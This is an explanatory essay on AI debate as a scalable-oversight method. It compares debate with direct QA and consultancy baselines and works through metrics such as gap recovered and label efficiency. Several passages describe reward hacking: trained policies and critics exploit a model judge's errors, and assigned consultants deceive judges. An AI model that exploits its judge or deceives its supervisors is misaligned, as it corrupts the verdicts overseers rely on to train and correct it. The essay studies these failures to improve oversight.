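# Baselines and metrics for the claim that AI debate saves supervision

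## What debate is and what it could save

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system on questions that the supervisor cannot reliably answer alone. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward from which the models learn. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker supervisors give correct feedback to stronger systems. Supervision is scarce, and advocates hope that a model will learn more from each verdict, or each hour of a judge's attention, when two debaters have first searched each other's case for weak points. Whether an experiment shows this depends on how the experimenters measure supervision and what they compare debate with.

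### How a debate runs

In the original version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript (question, answers and statements) and decides which debater gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning. One model usually plays both sides.

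Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before the passport came up would have picked Bali for a poor reason, and one who stopped just after it came up would have picked Alaska. The transcript stays short because the debaters follow a single line of dispute instead of listing everything relevant to the two places.

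The method rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training should lead to it. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

The argument for very large savings comes from complexity theory. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are among the first 2^20 (about a million) whole numbers. The judge can add and can test one number for primality, but cannot do the whole count. The debater must also give the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half, and so on. After twenty halvings the dispute concerns a single number, so the judge does one primality test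 and some addition instead of about a million tests.

With optimal play and a judge limited to efficient (polynomial-time) computation, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single answer and its supporting evidence can settle only problems in NP, a class most theorists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and involved no language.

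### Why it is a training method

Irving and colleagues wanted debates to shape what a model learns during training, rather than to answer questions directly by taking the winner's answer. They called alignment "a training-time problem" because a model's behaviour and incentives are hard to repair afterwards. Once trained, the model can give its opening answer without an opponent or a judge. Judging is therefore needed only during training, and every later answer benefits from it.

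They also expected human time to run short during training, so they proposed a reward predictor, a model that learns to imitate human verdicts and then judges most of the debates. They argued that if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, the predictor can be less capable than the debaters and will need less data. This is an early form of the claim that debate saves labels, but they did not measure the saving.

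*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports training of this kind at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a model judge supplies the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the same model, under a different prompt, then writes a critique of it. The judge, a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) that stays fixed throughout training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

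Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that deployment keeps only the solver's first response. They think fast human verdicts are impractical when one attempt can run to millions of tokens, so in their scheme people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Replacing human judges with a model saves human labels with or without debate, so isolating debate's contribution requires a comparison with the same model judge working without a debate.

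Most earlier experiments held debates but did not train models on the verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, state that their results give no direct evidence about debate as a training method. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, likewise said that studies had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, while the goal is for trained models to become more accurate. He also expected debate to need many people in the loop and investment comparable to that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings.

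### The kinds of task

Results vary a good deal with the task. Two features matter most: what the judge can see, and where the answers come from.

In many studies the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited people, many of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The judge saw the question, two possible answers, the arguments and short quotations that software had verified as verbatim. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection with language models as debaters. The design goes back to the 2018 paper, which suggested that debaters reveal small pieces of a question too large for the judge to take in. It is also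 a convenient way to simulate debaters who are more capable than the judge, since they know more even if they reason no better.

A drawback of the stand-in is that judges in the New York study began with almost no idea which answer was right, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Nearly any procedure that shows such a judge relevant passages will help. An improvement over unaided guessing therefore combines the benefit of seeing the text with the benefit of having opponents argue over it.

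In other tasks, the judge sees the whole of a hard problem, such as a mathematics problem or a graduate-level science question, and can try to solve it and ignore the debaters. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks of both sorts, with models as judges. Judges did better with debate than unaided when a text was hidden from them, but on other tasks debate gave a small advantage or none. Khan and colleagues had also found no gain on visible problems when GPT-4 debaters argued before the weaker Claude 2. Those are old models, and the null results may reflect their skill at judging more than the value of debate. Still, visible problems more closely match the case that worries people, in which the AI system is better at thinking and the human can read everything it reads.

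The other feature is where the answers come from. Many experiments supply one right answer and one wrong answer, and assign a debater to each. Random guessing then scores 50%, which makes results easy to interpret, but someone had to know the correct answer to build the question. In real use, both answers might be wrong, and Michael called choosing between two wrong answers an underexplored problem. When the model generates its own answer, as in the 2026 training experiment, the judge must accept or reject an answer nobody has checked. Experimenters can then measure both policy accuracy, the share of the trained model's own answers that are correct, and judge accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct.

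### What experimenters compare debate with

Six comparison conditions recur, under varying names:

- In direct question answering (direct QA), the judge answers the question with no help from another model.
- In answer-only judging, the judge sees a proposed answer and marks it right or wrong, with no arguments for or against it; the single-player baseline of the 2026 experiment comes close, since its judge reads the written solution and no critique.
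- In assigned consultancy, one model argues for an answer that the experimenters gave it, which is wrong half the time.
- In open consultancy, one model chooses its own answer and argues for it, much like a chatbot whose user must decide whether to accept its answer, a situation that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens to consultancy.
- In double consultancy, which Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, introduced, the judge reads two separate one-sided cases, one for each answer, with no rebuttal between them.
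- An oracle condition sets a ceiling by giving the judge the full evidence, or by taking the reward from the correct answer.

### Four meanings of "saving supervision"

The simplest claim for debate is that it makes judges' verdicts more accurate. In the New York experiment, judges reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% under assigned consultancy. A policy trained on more accurate verdicts may or may not improve as well, because training tends to average out a judge's random mistakes and exploit the systematic ones. Two equally accurate judges can therefore produce policies of very different quality.

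A second claim concerns labels. A label is one verdict or correct answer that a supervisor supplies and that someone uses to train, tune or select a system. Let N_debate(a) be the number of labels that debate training needs before the policy reaches accuracy a, and N_base(a) the number that a rival method needs. The label efficiency of debate relative to that rival is

N_base(a) / N_debate(a).

If the rival method needs 12,000 labels to reach 75% accuracy and debate needs 4,000, the ratio is 3. A ratio below 1 means debate uses more labels than the rival. Debate experiments have mostly reported accuracies, and converting an accuracy into a number of labels takes further assumptions.

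The ratio can change with the chosen accuracy. In the 2026 experiment, policy accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because the experimenters cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch to train the critic. At modest accuracies, the ratio may well be below 1. Between 72.6% and 74.7%, it has no finite value because the baseline never reached those accuracies. The ratio also depends on whose labels are counted. Neither training run used human verdicts, so the ratio would be zero over zero for human labels and can be computed only for the model judge's verdicts.

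A third claim is that debate takes fewer judge hours, and testing it requires timing judges or at least measuring how much they read. Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% of the length of consultancies. That figure matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 per debate against 4.0 per consultancy. But debaters wrote more in each round, about 1,320 characters against 1,000. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,560 characters per debate and 4,020 per consultancy, a saving in text of about a tenth. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and capped transcripts at 900 words under both procedures, so their design could not show a saving in reading. Twelve of the sixteen judges who answered their survey found debates easier to judge, which is encouraging but is not a measure of time.

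The fourth claim is that training stays useful for longer without new labels. Under RLAIF, a policy can learn to raise its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right, which is called judge hacking. In the 2026 baseline, reward kept rising while policy accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. The saving is in the labels needed to choose when to stop training. A team with no correct answers to check against cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so it needs either those labels or a method that does little harm if training continues past the peak.

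The stability depended on a word limit for the critic, which the experimenters tested up to 150 words. In preliminary runs without limits, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge, and accuracy collapsed. A team without the correct answers would have noticed the lopsided win rate but could not have measured the drop in accuracy.

One of these claims can be true when the other is false. In an invented example, a supervisor has 100 proposed answers to accept or reject. Answer-only judging takes 2 minutes per verdict and is right 70% of the time, while debate takes 15 minutes per verdict and is right 80% of the time. The first claim holds here, because debate is more accurate by ten percentage points.

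Suppose five people instead judge each proposed answer without a debate, and the majority verdict is used. If their errors are independent, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Five verdicts take 10 minutes. For the whole set, the majority method takes 16 hours and 40 minutes and gets about 84 answers right, while debate takes 25 hours and gets 80 right. Debate therefore uses more judge hours, although it needs only 100 verdicts compared with 500 for the majority method. The majority method's accuracy depends on the judges' errors being independent. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

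## Comparing debate with a judge who decides alone or knows the answer

The simplest test of debate is to compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with the judge's accuracy when answering alone (direct QA). If accuracy is lower after the debate, the debate has done harm. In reading tasks, the upper baseline is the accuracy of a judge who has the full text. The difference between the two baselines is normally the most that help could add to the judge's accuracy.

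### How gap recovered works

Let f be the judge's accuracy at the floor, c the accuracy at the ceiling and p the accuracy after a debate. Gap recovered is

(p − f) / (c − f).

To derive the formula, suppose a judge reads the full text for a share g of the questions and decides unaided on the rest. That judge's accuracy is gc + (1 − g)f. Setting this equal to p and solving for g gives the formula. A value of 60% means that debate helped about as much as letting the judge read the text on six questions in ten. The value is negative when debate lowers the judge's accuracy. It can exceed 100% because judges make mistakes even when they can read the full text.

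Khan and colleagues report that model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and 48% unaided, while human judges reached 88% and 60%. A model judge with the full story scored 92.5%. Using the more exact debate figure of 75.6%, gap recovered for the model judge is

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 = 62%.

Their own figure, for a set of 400 questions, is 60%. The two figures agree if the floor on that set was about 50%, the score for guessing.

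The human figure is much less certain because Khan and colleagues didn't measure a human ceiling. They used one from Pang and colleagues, who built the QuALITY collection of reading questions and found that people with access to the text answered 89% of its hard questions correctly. With that ceiling, debate recovers 28 of 29 points, or 97%. But Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly, so they expected the true ceiling to be higher. Debate recovers 80% if the ceiling is 95%, and 70% if it is 100%. The human floor also came from a separate batch of 24 questions, not the 47 used for debate, but this matters less. With a ceiling of 95%, raising the floor five points gives 77%, and lowering it five points gives 83%.

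Two things can inflate gap recovered without any improvement in debate. One is a floor that is too low. The formula can be rewritten as

1 − (c − p) / (c − f),

where a lower f makes the denominator larger and so raises the result, as long as p is below c. Had the unaided model judge in the example above scored 60% instead of 48%, debate would have recovered 48% of the gap. A floor of 70% would have cut that to 25%. An experimenter can produce a low floor by accident, for example by asking for an instant answer to a problem that needs working out, or by counting badly formatted replies as wrong.

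The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues may have underestimated how well judges do alone, because its unaided judges had to state only an answer, while the debaters wrote out private reasoning before every argument. Kenton and colleagues tested this by letting the judges reason step by step and, separately, by showing them six worked examples. Neither change helped consistently, and reasoning sometimes made the judges worse. The unaided judges therefore seem to be a fair lower baseline for the models used in the study.

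The other source of inflation is a small gap. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, a model may know the answer without seeing the article, so hiding the article lowers its accuracy only slightly. In an invented task of this sort with 128 questions, a floor of 80%, a ceiling of 84% and debate at 82%, debate recovers 50% of the gap. One more correct verdict would raise its accuracy by 0.8 points and gap recovered by about 20. The 50% is very unreliable, because the standard error of a single accuracy on 128 questions is about 3.5 points, nearly the size of the gap.

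Gap recovered can also fall while the verdicts stay just as accurate. When Khan and colleagues tried stronger judge models, accuracy under assigned consultancy barely changed, but the unaided and full-text accuracies rose, so consultancy recovered a smaller share of the gap. Readers therefore need all three accuracies to interpret a gap-recovered figure.

### Why hiding the text favours debate

When the judge can't see the story, almost any genuine quotation from it can help. In the Khan experiment, as in the New York study, software verified quotations, so the judge could trust the quoted words even when the debater was arguing for the wrong answer.

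Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Arguments lowered accuracy when added to quotations because they helped the debater on the wrong side. Khan and colleagues still used both in the main experiment because people find that format more natural. In their survey, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

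Extra rounds did not help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and in the first round the debaters write simultaneously, so neither has answered the other. Much of the advantage over direct QA therefore comes from well-chosen evidence, and perhaps little from refutation, at least with these models. Choosing evidence for opposite sides may still matter, since each debater has a reason to find passages the other would leave out.

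The consultancy results fit this reading better for people than for models. Human judges who heard one adviser, wrong half the time, reached 78%, which is 18 of the 28 points they gained from debate over deciding alone. Model judges also gained 28 points from debate, but with an adviser they gained only six, reaching 54%.

Kenton and colleagues suggest from the same evidence that the quotation checker raised accuracy more than the argument did, and they doubt that people overseeing a superhuman system would have such a tool. Their scepticism seems right for questions of mathematics or strategy, where matching strings of text can't settle a dispute. It does less damage to the case for debate when the supervisor's problem is that the evidence is too long to read.

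Debate does not always help a judge who cannot see the text. Parrish and colleagues ran two studies in 2022 with human debaters and human judges on QuALITY questions, one with single-turn debates and the other with two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate did not significantly improve judge accuracy in either study. Khan's model judges needed no more than two rounds, so the shortness of the debates may not explain these results.

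The debaters' skill is a likelier explanation. Michael's group at New York University found that debate helped judges when the debaters were human, but found no benefit when GPT-4 replaced them. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found that in 67% of them, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Debate can help a great deal when the judge can't see the text, but that benefit can be lost if the debaters quote the wrong passages.

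### When nothing is hidden

Direct QA is harder to beat when the judge can read the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine question sets and had copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate them before four model judges. In three sets, only the debaters could read an accompanying article or expert explanation. In five others, which covered science, arithmetic, logic and common misconceptions, the judge saw everything. The ninth set combined text with images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

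The table gives the results for the first eight sets, using a 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each result is compared with that of the same judge working alone and without the article.

| Judge | Debate against direct QA, article hidden | Debate against direct QA, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
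| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Three of the four judges gained from debate when the article was hidden from them. All four, including Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better when they read the article than when they relied on debate. Judges always lost some of the article's information when they got it through debaters.

With nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 improved with debate. Its p-value means that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if debate had no effect. This is weak evidence, because it is the only favourable result among four judges. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the informative cases, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and they think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from the arguments.

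Debate looks much better when the baseline is assigned consultancy, which it beat both on the tasks with an article and on those without. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, consultancy was significantly worse than every alternative, while debate and direct QA did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). That judge already did as well alone as after a debate, and a consultant who was wrong half the time made its answers worse. An experimenter who compared debate only with consultancy would have reported a clear success on tasks where debate added little or nothing to the judge's unaided performance. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

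To see why the arguments did not help more, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had given the wrong verdict. Twelve came from a set of logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case, so the judge had the information but failed to use it. They suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly but not to weigh two opposing cases. If so, training models as judges might change the result.

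Khan and colleagues had found much the same on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. They compared debate with a demanding baseline, the best of four ways of prompting a single model, and debate scored lower on nine of the ten. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On a set of very hard science questions, they noticed informally that the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively.

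When the judge can already see the whole problem, there is no article to reveal, so the ceiling also needs a new definition. Scoring against the correct answers sets it at 100%, which no real judge could reach. Another option is the stronger model's own accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, working alone, answered 84% of the visible text questions correctly, so a perfect judge of its choices would reach at least 84%. The gap recovered depends on which ceiling the experimenter picks, so for visible problems it is usually clearer to report the difference from direct QA in percentage points.

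### Recording the judge's answer before the debate

An experimenter can ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, instead of running direct QA as a separate condition. Both answers come from the same person on the same question, which avoids the mismatch between 24 and 47 questions in the Khan study. Comparing the answers also shows whether debate corrected judges who began wrong or misled judges who began right.

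*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 507 people in five conditions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no private text, and each wrote three turns of about 100 words.

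Carro and colleagues had about half the judges start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also get a more specific question about supersonic aviation policy wrong.

With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). With assigned consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. These percentages match an increase from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people in the debate group, and a decrease from 41 to 39 among 80 people in the consultancy group.

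The change in accuracy was 18.8 points better under debate than under consultancy, but about ten of those points arise because the debate group started lower. Final accuracy was only 8.9 points higher under debate, with a standard error of about 7.6. The difference in changes is the right measure if people's first answers carry over completely into their last, and the difference in final accuracy is right if people decide afresh after reading. The truth is probably in between, which puts debate ahead of consultancy by an uncertain margin.

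When initial accuracy is below chance, confusion alone can also raise it. If the debates had taught people nothing and everyone had replaced their first answer with a coin toss, accuracy in the debate group would have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, more than half of the gain that Carro and colleagues observed. Accuracy in the consultancy group would have fallen by about one percentage point. The debate group's final result, 53 correct answers out of 92, is not clearly better than chance (p ≈ 0.18).

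Results from two other groups in the experiment make this explanation less likely. People in these groups read a debate and answered alone before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, weighted by the sizes their percentages imply, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, whereas random guessing would have added less than two points. This pooled figure is better evidence that debate helped than the headline result, though answers from people in the same discussion group are not fully independent.

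The decision to have about half the judges begin with a mistaken belief has its own effect on the size of the gain. Let s be the share of judges who start with the right answer, h the share of those who keep it, and r the share of the others whom debate corrects. The gain in accuracy is

(1 − s)r − s(1 − h).

Suppose 80% of judges who start right stay right (h) and 40% of those who start wrong are corrected (r). If half the judges start right, debate corrects 20 in every hundred and misleads 10, for a gain of ten points. If 80% start right, the same debates correct 8 and mislead 16, for a loss of eight points. The balanced design is good for measuring h and r because it supplies plenty of judges of both kinds, but it is poor for predicting the gain for real supervisors, who may start right much more or much less than half the time. Balancing general beliefs also failed to equalise the accuracy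 of people's specific answers, which is why the debate and consultancy groups started ten points apart.

In the same study, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.8% before debate and 91.3% after when it judged from its own beliefs. Carro and colleagues then instructed it to start with a true belief in half the runs and a false one in the other half, and its accuracy rose from 50.3% before debate to 60.1% after. Debate improved its accuracy only when the instructions made it start out wrong more often.

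An instructed belief is also an odd stand-in for a sincere mistake, since the model may still know the right answer and be playing a part. Without such instructions, the results were mixed:

- GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044).
- Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that missed significance (p = 0.068).
- Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o showed no significant change.
- Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

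Several of these judges are much newer than the ones in the 2024 experiments, so the use of early models does not fully explain the lack of a reliable gain on visible problems. Stronger judges can benefit from debate, as GPT-5.2 did. But most of the larger models were already right at least 85% of the time before the debate, so they had far more correct answers that debate could change than wrong ones it could correct.

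Comparing a judge's answers before and after a debate does not isolate the debate's effect. Judges have spent several minutes on the question by the time they give their second answer, and people sometimes correct themselves just by thinking again. Others may keep their first answer because they have already committed to it. A control group that answers twice, with a pause but no debate, would show the combined effect of rethinking and commitment.

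### What beating direct QA shows about labels

When debate beats direct QA, its verdicts contain information that the judge could not have supplied alone. This can matter a lot when the verdicts are used as labels, because an unaided model judge with 48% accuracy produces labels no better than noise, and collecting more of them will not help.

People judging alone without the story were right 60% of the time, and people who judged after a debate were right 88% of the time. If the first group's errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 33 of them to match one person who had seen a debate. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because people without the story go by what sounds plausible, and Khan and colleagues had paired each correct answer with the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting. Many judges would choose the same wrong answer, so even 33 might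 be too few.

The experimenters created this large saving by withholding the text from the judge. A team that had the story would give it to the judge, and in the Khan experiment a model judge that read it was right 92.5% of the time, against 75.6% after debate. The realistic claim is that debate saves reading. The stories run to about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words, while a transcript has at most 900 words. If human judges lose only a little accuracy by reading the transcript instead, debate could be worthwhile for a single question. But someone who has read a story can answer any number of questions about it, while each new debate adds another transcript to read. After six full-length debates, the judge has read more words than the story contains.

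A team could use direct QA to collect labels on visible problems, so beating it would be much stronger evidence of a saving. The model-judge experiments do not show that debate reliably beats it. The results for people in the Carro study are more encouraging, with the pooled gain of about ten points, but those people also spent longer on each question, so any saving in labels would have to be weighed against the extra time.

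Even if debate clearly beat direct QA, the comparison would not show how much of the benefit came from having an opponent and how much came from just hearing a better-informed model.

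## Comparing debate with an adviser assigned an answer

Assigned consultancy is debate with one of the two experts removed. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find out what the opposing expert adds.

### How a consultancy runs

The experimenters take a question with one right and one wrong answer and randomly choose which answer the consultant will defend. The judge, who sees both answers but not the story, first gives each a probability. The consultant then writes up to 1,500 characters for the assigned answer, including up to 500 characters of verified quotation. The judge replies with questions or doubts, revises the probabilities, and either ends the session or accepts a small scoring penalty for another round. Each debater gets half the consultant's allowance, so the total limits on argument and quotation per round are the same under both procedures.

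The even odds also match those of debate. If the consultant were right 80% of the time, a judge could score 80% just by agreeing, and the comparison would partly measure how much the consultant knows. At even odds, an expert's support for an answer carries no information by itself, so the judge has to learn something from the case the expert makes.

Michael and colleagues call the procedure a worst-case variant of RLHF. In RLHF, too, a person rates the output of one expert who may be unreliable, and if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful. The consultant's deliberate dishonesty represents faults that RLHF may produce unintentionally, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

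### The New York results

Nineteen people served as both speakers and judges. Michael and colleagues also ran both procedures with GPT-4 as the speaker, always before human judges.

| Speakers and procedure | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New quotation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 362 characters |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 characters |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 127 characters |
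| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 characters |

With human speakers, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). The size of this advantage is very uncertain, since the counts give a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about 21 points. Michael and colleagues estimated from surveys of the debaters that a perfect judge would agree with the official answers about 92.5% of the time. Debate recovered 80% of the gap between 50% and that ceiling, and consultancy recovered 56%.

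Michael and colleagues did not fully control which sessions used debate and which used consultancy. They collected data from February to August 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. Judges also differed a lot in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. The researchers ran partial checks for these problems, but the p-value is so close to 0.05 that a modest difference in who judged which sessions could affect whether the result is significant.

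Judges were more accurate in debates even though they saw less evidence, an average of 3.5% of the story in a human debate compared with 5.8% in a consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to believe a consultant's claims without quotes, so consultants have to keep quoting. A debater's claim gains some credibility when an opponent who has read the same story fails to refute it.

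Michael and colleagues' analysis of the wrong verdicts supports this. In 52% of the mistaken human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to supply it. Even so, in 46% of the mistaken debates the honest debater left important evidence unused. A quarter of the mistaken debates ended after a single round, before either debater could answer the other, and Michael and colleagues point out that requiring a second round would easily prevent this.

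The samples with GPT-4 as the speaker are so small that debate could have been about 10 points better than consultancy or 15 points worse, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that an opponent was useless. A consultant's skill seems to matter, but the averages in the table don't show how.

### Splitting accuracy by what the consultant argued

Let h be the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the right answer, and d the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong one. Each case makes up half the sessions, so overall accuracy is

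(h + d) / 2.

Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so d was 60%. If the random assignments split evenly, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that h was about 88%. GPT-4 produced the opposite pattern, with judges right 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

Judges did better with a lying adviser, which seems odd. Michael and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-4 lied badly. A judge who caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to produce good arguments for the other answer, had a strong sign that it was defending the wrong one. When GPT-4 was honest, the judge had no equally strong sign that it was defending the right answer, and could keep wondering whether they had missed a lie. They add that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar. GPT-4 was also a poor advocate,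 quoting less than half as much per round as the human speakers and often repeating quotations.

The split explains why human consultants left judges less accurate overall than GPT-4 did, despite being better at the job. With human consultants, h was 14 points higher and d was 27 points lower. These changes average to a loss of 6.5 points, which accounts for the drop in overall accuracy from about 80% to 74%.

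### What a trusting judge scores

The judge is right about an honest consultant by agreeing, and wrong about a dishonest one by agreeing. The share of dishonest consultants whom the judge believes is therefore 1 − d, and the accuracy formula can be rewritten as

1/2 + [h − (1 − d)] / 2.

Accuracy depends only on how much more often the judge agrees with a consultant who is right than with one who is wrong. The table compares results for the two kinds of consultant in the New York study with results for two hypothetical judges.

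| Case | Agrees when consultant is right | Agrees when consultant is wrong | Agrees overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultant | 88% | 40% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4 consultant | 74% | 13% | 44% | 80% |
| Judge who always agrees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Judge who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%, however well the consultant knows the story, because the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer to argue for half the time. The same judge would do very well with an adviser who was free to tell the truth and usually did.

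Some real judges come close to this. Michael said in his 2024 talk that the model judge in the Khan experiment was far too exploitable and believed the consultant roughly 90% of the time. A judge that agrees that often must agree with at least 80% of the wrong consultants, even if it agrees with every right one, so its accuracy is at most (100 + 20)/2, or 60%. The model judges scored 54%.

Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with those judges is therefore due in large part to their credulity. Debate has a real advantage because a judge can't defer to two debaters who disagree, but a judge trained to be more sceptical might get much of the same benefit without a second debater. Partly to deal with this problem, Michael trained a calibrated judge in a follow-up study with Arnesen and Rein. A calibrated judge's stated confidence should match how often it is right. With human judges, who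 were less easily led, Khan and colleagues found a lead of only ten points, the same as in New York.

People can be too trusting as well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes some of the baselines in this literature as conditions that could induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy was close to 50% after hearing an assigned consultant. They could have reached that figure by believing almost everything, or by learning nothing and guessing. Someone trying to improve the baseline would need to know which, because warnings might help people who believe everything, while people who are guessing need better evidence. Experimenters should report h and d whenever they report consultancy accuracy.

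### The case for testing on many wrong answers

The argument for assigned consultancy is that an experiment needs to measure how often the judge catches a wrong answer. A supervisor who approves both right and wrong answers during training doesn't teach the model to tell them apart.

A representative sample may contain too few wrong answers to estimate d precisely. If a model is right 95% of the time and the experimenters run 96 sessions, only about five will involve a wrong answer. If the true value of d is 60%, an estimate from five cases has a standard error of about 22 points. With random assignment, there are about 48 such cases and the standard error falls to 7 points.

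There is also a mathematical reason to weight the two cases equally. Suppose training gives a model a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. A right answer earns h on average and a wrong one earns 1 − d, so the advantage of being right is

h − (1 − d) = h + d − 1.

The honest consultant's win rate minus the dishonest consultant's is twice the consultancy accuracy, minus one. For the human consultants, this difference is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48. For the human debaters, it is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. For the judge who always agrees with the consultant, it is zero. If that judge supervised a model that was right 95% of the time, 95% of the verdicts would be correct, but the model would have no incentive to correct its remaining errors.

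The 50/50 average is therefore a sensible measure of incentives, even though no real model is wrong half the time. But it is an average over questions, and on some of them the wrong answer may earn more reward than the right one. Training could make the model worse on those questions.

People who find the setup artificial sometimes accept a version of this defence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *When does debate help a weak judge* granted that letting the consultant choose its answer seems more realistic, but argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case.

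### Why the assignment is unrealistic

No developer would order a model to argue for an answer chosen at random. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise notes that some comparisons force models to defend assigned positions, and it frames the test as whether a critic helps a judge check an answer. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2025 critique of using assigned consultancy as a benchmark. That critique proposes measuring how much an oversight method rewards truth-telling over deception. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects more broadly that debate experiments do not generalise to other methods.

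One part of the objection concerns the proportion of wrong answers. Michael and colleagues concede that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. If it is right a share q of the time, and the judge behaves as before, accuracy becomes

qh + (1 − q)d.

With the human consultants' figures, consultancy would match debate's 84% once q reached about 86%. Anyone who treats the ten-point lead as the gain a developer could expect in the share of correct verdicts is therefore assuming a very unreliable model.

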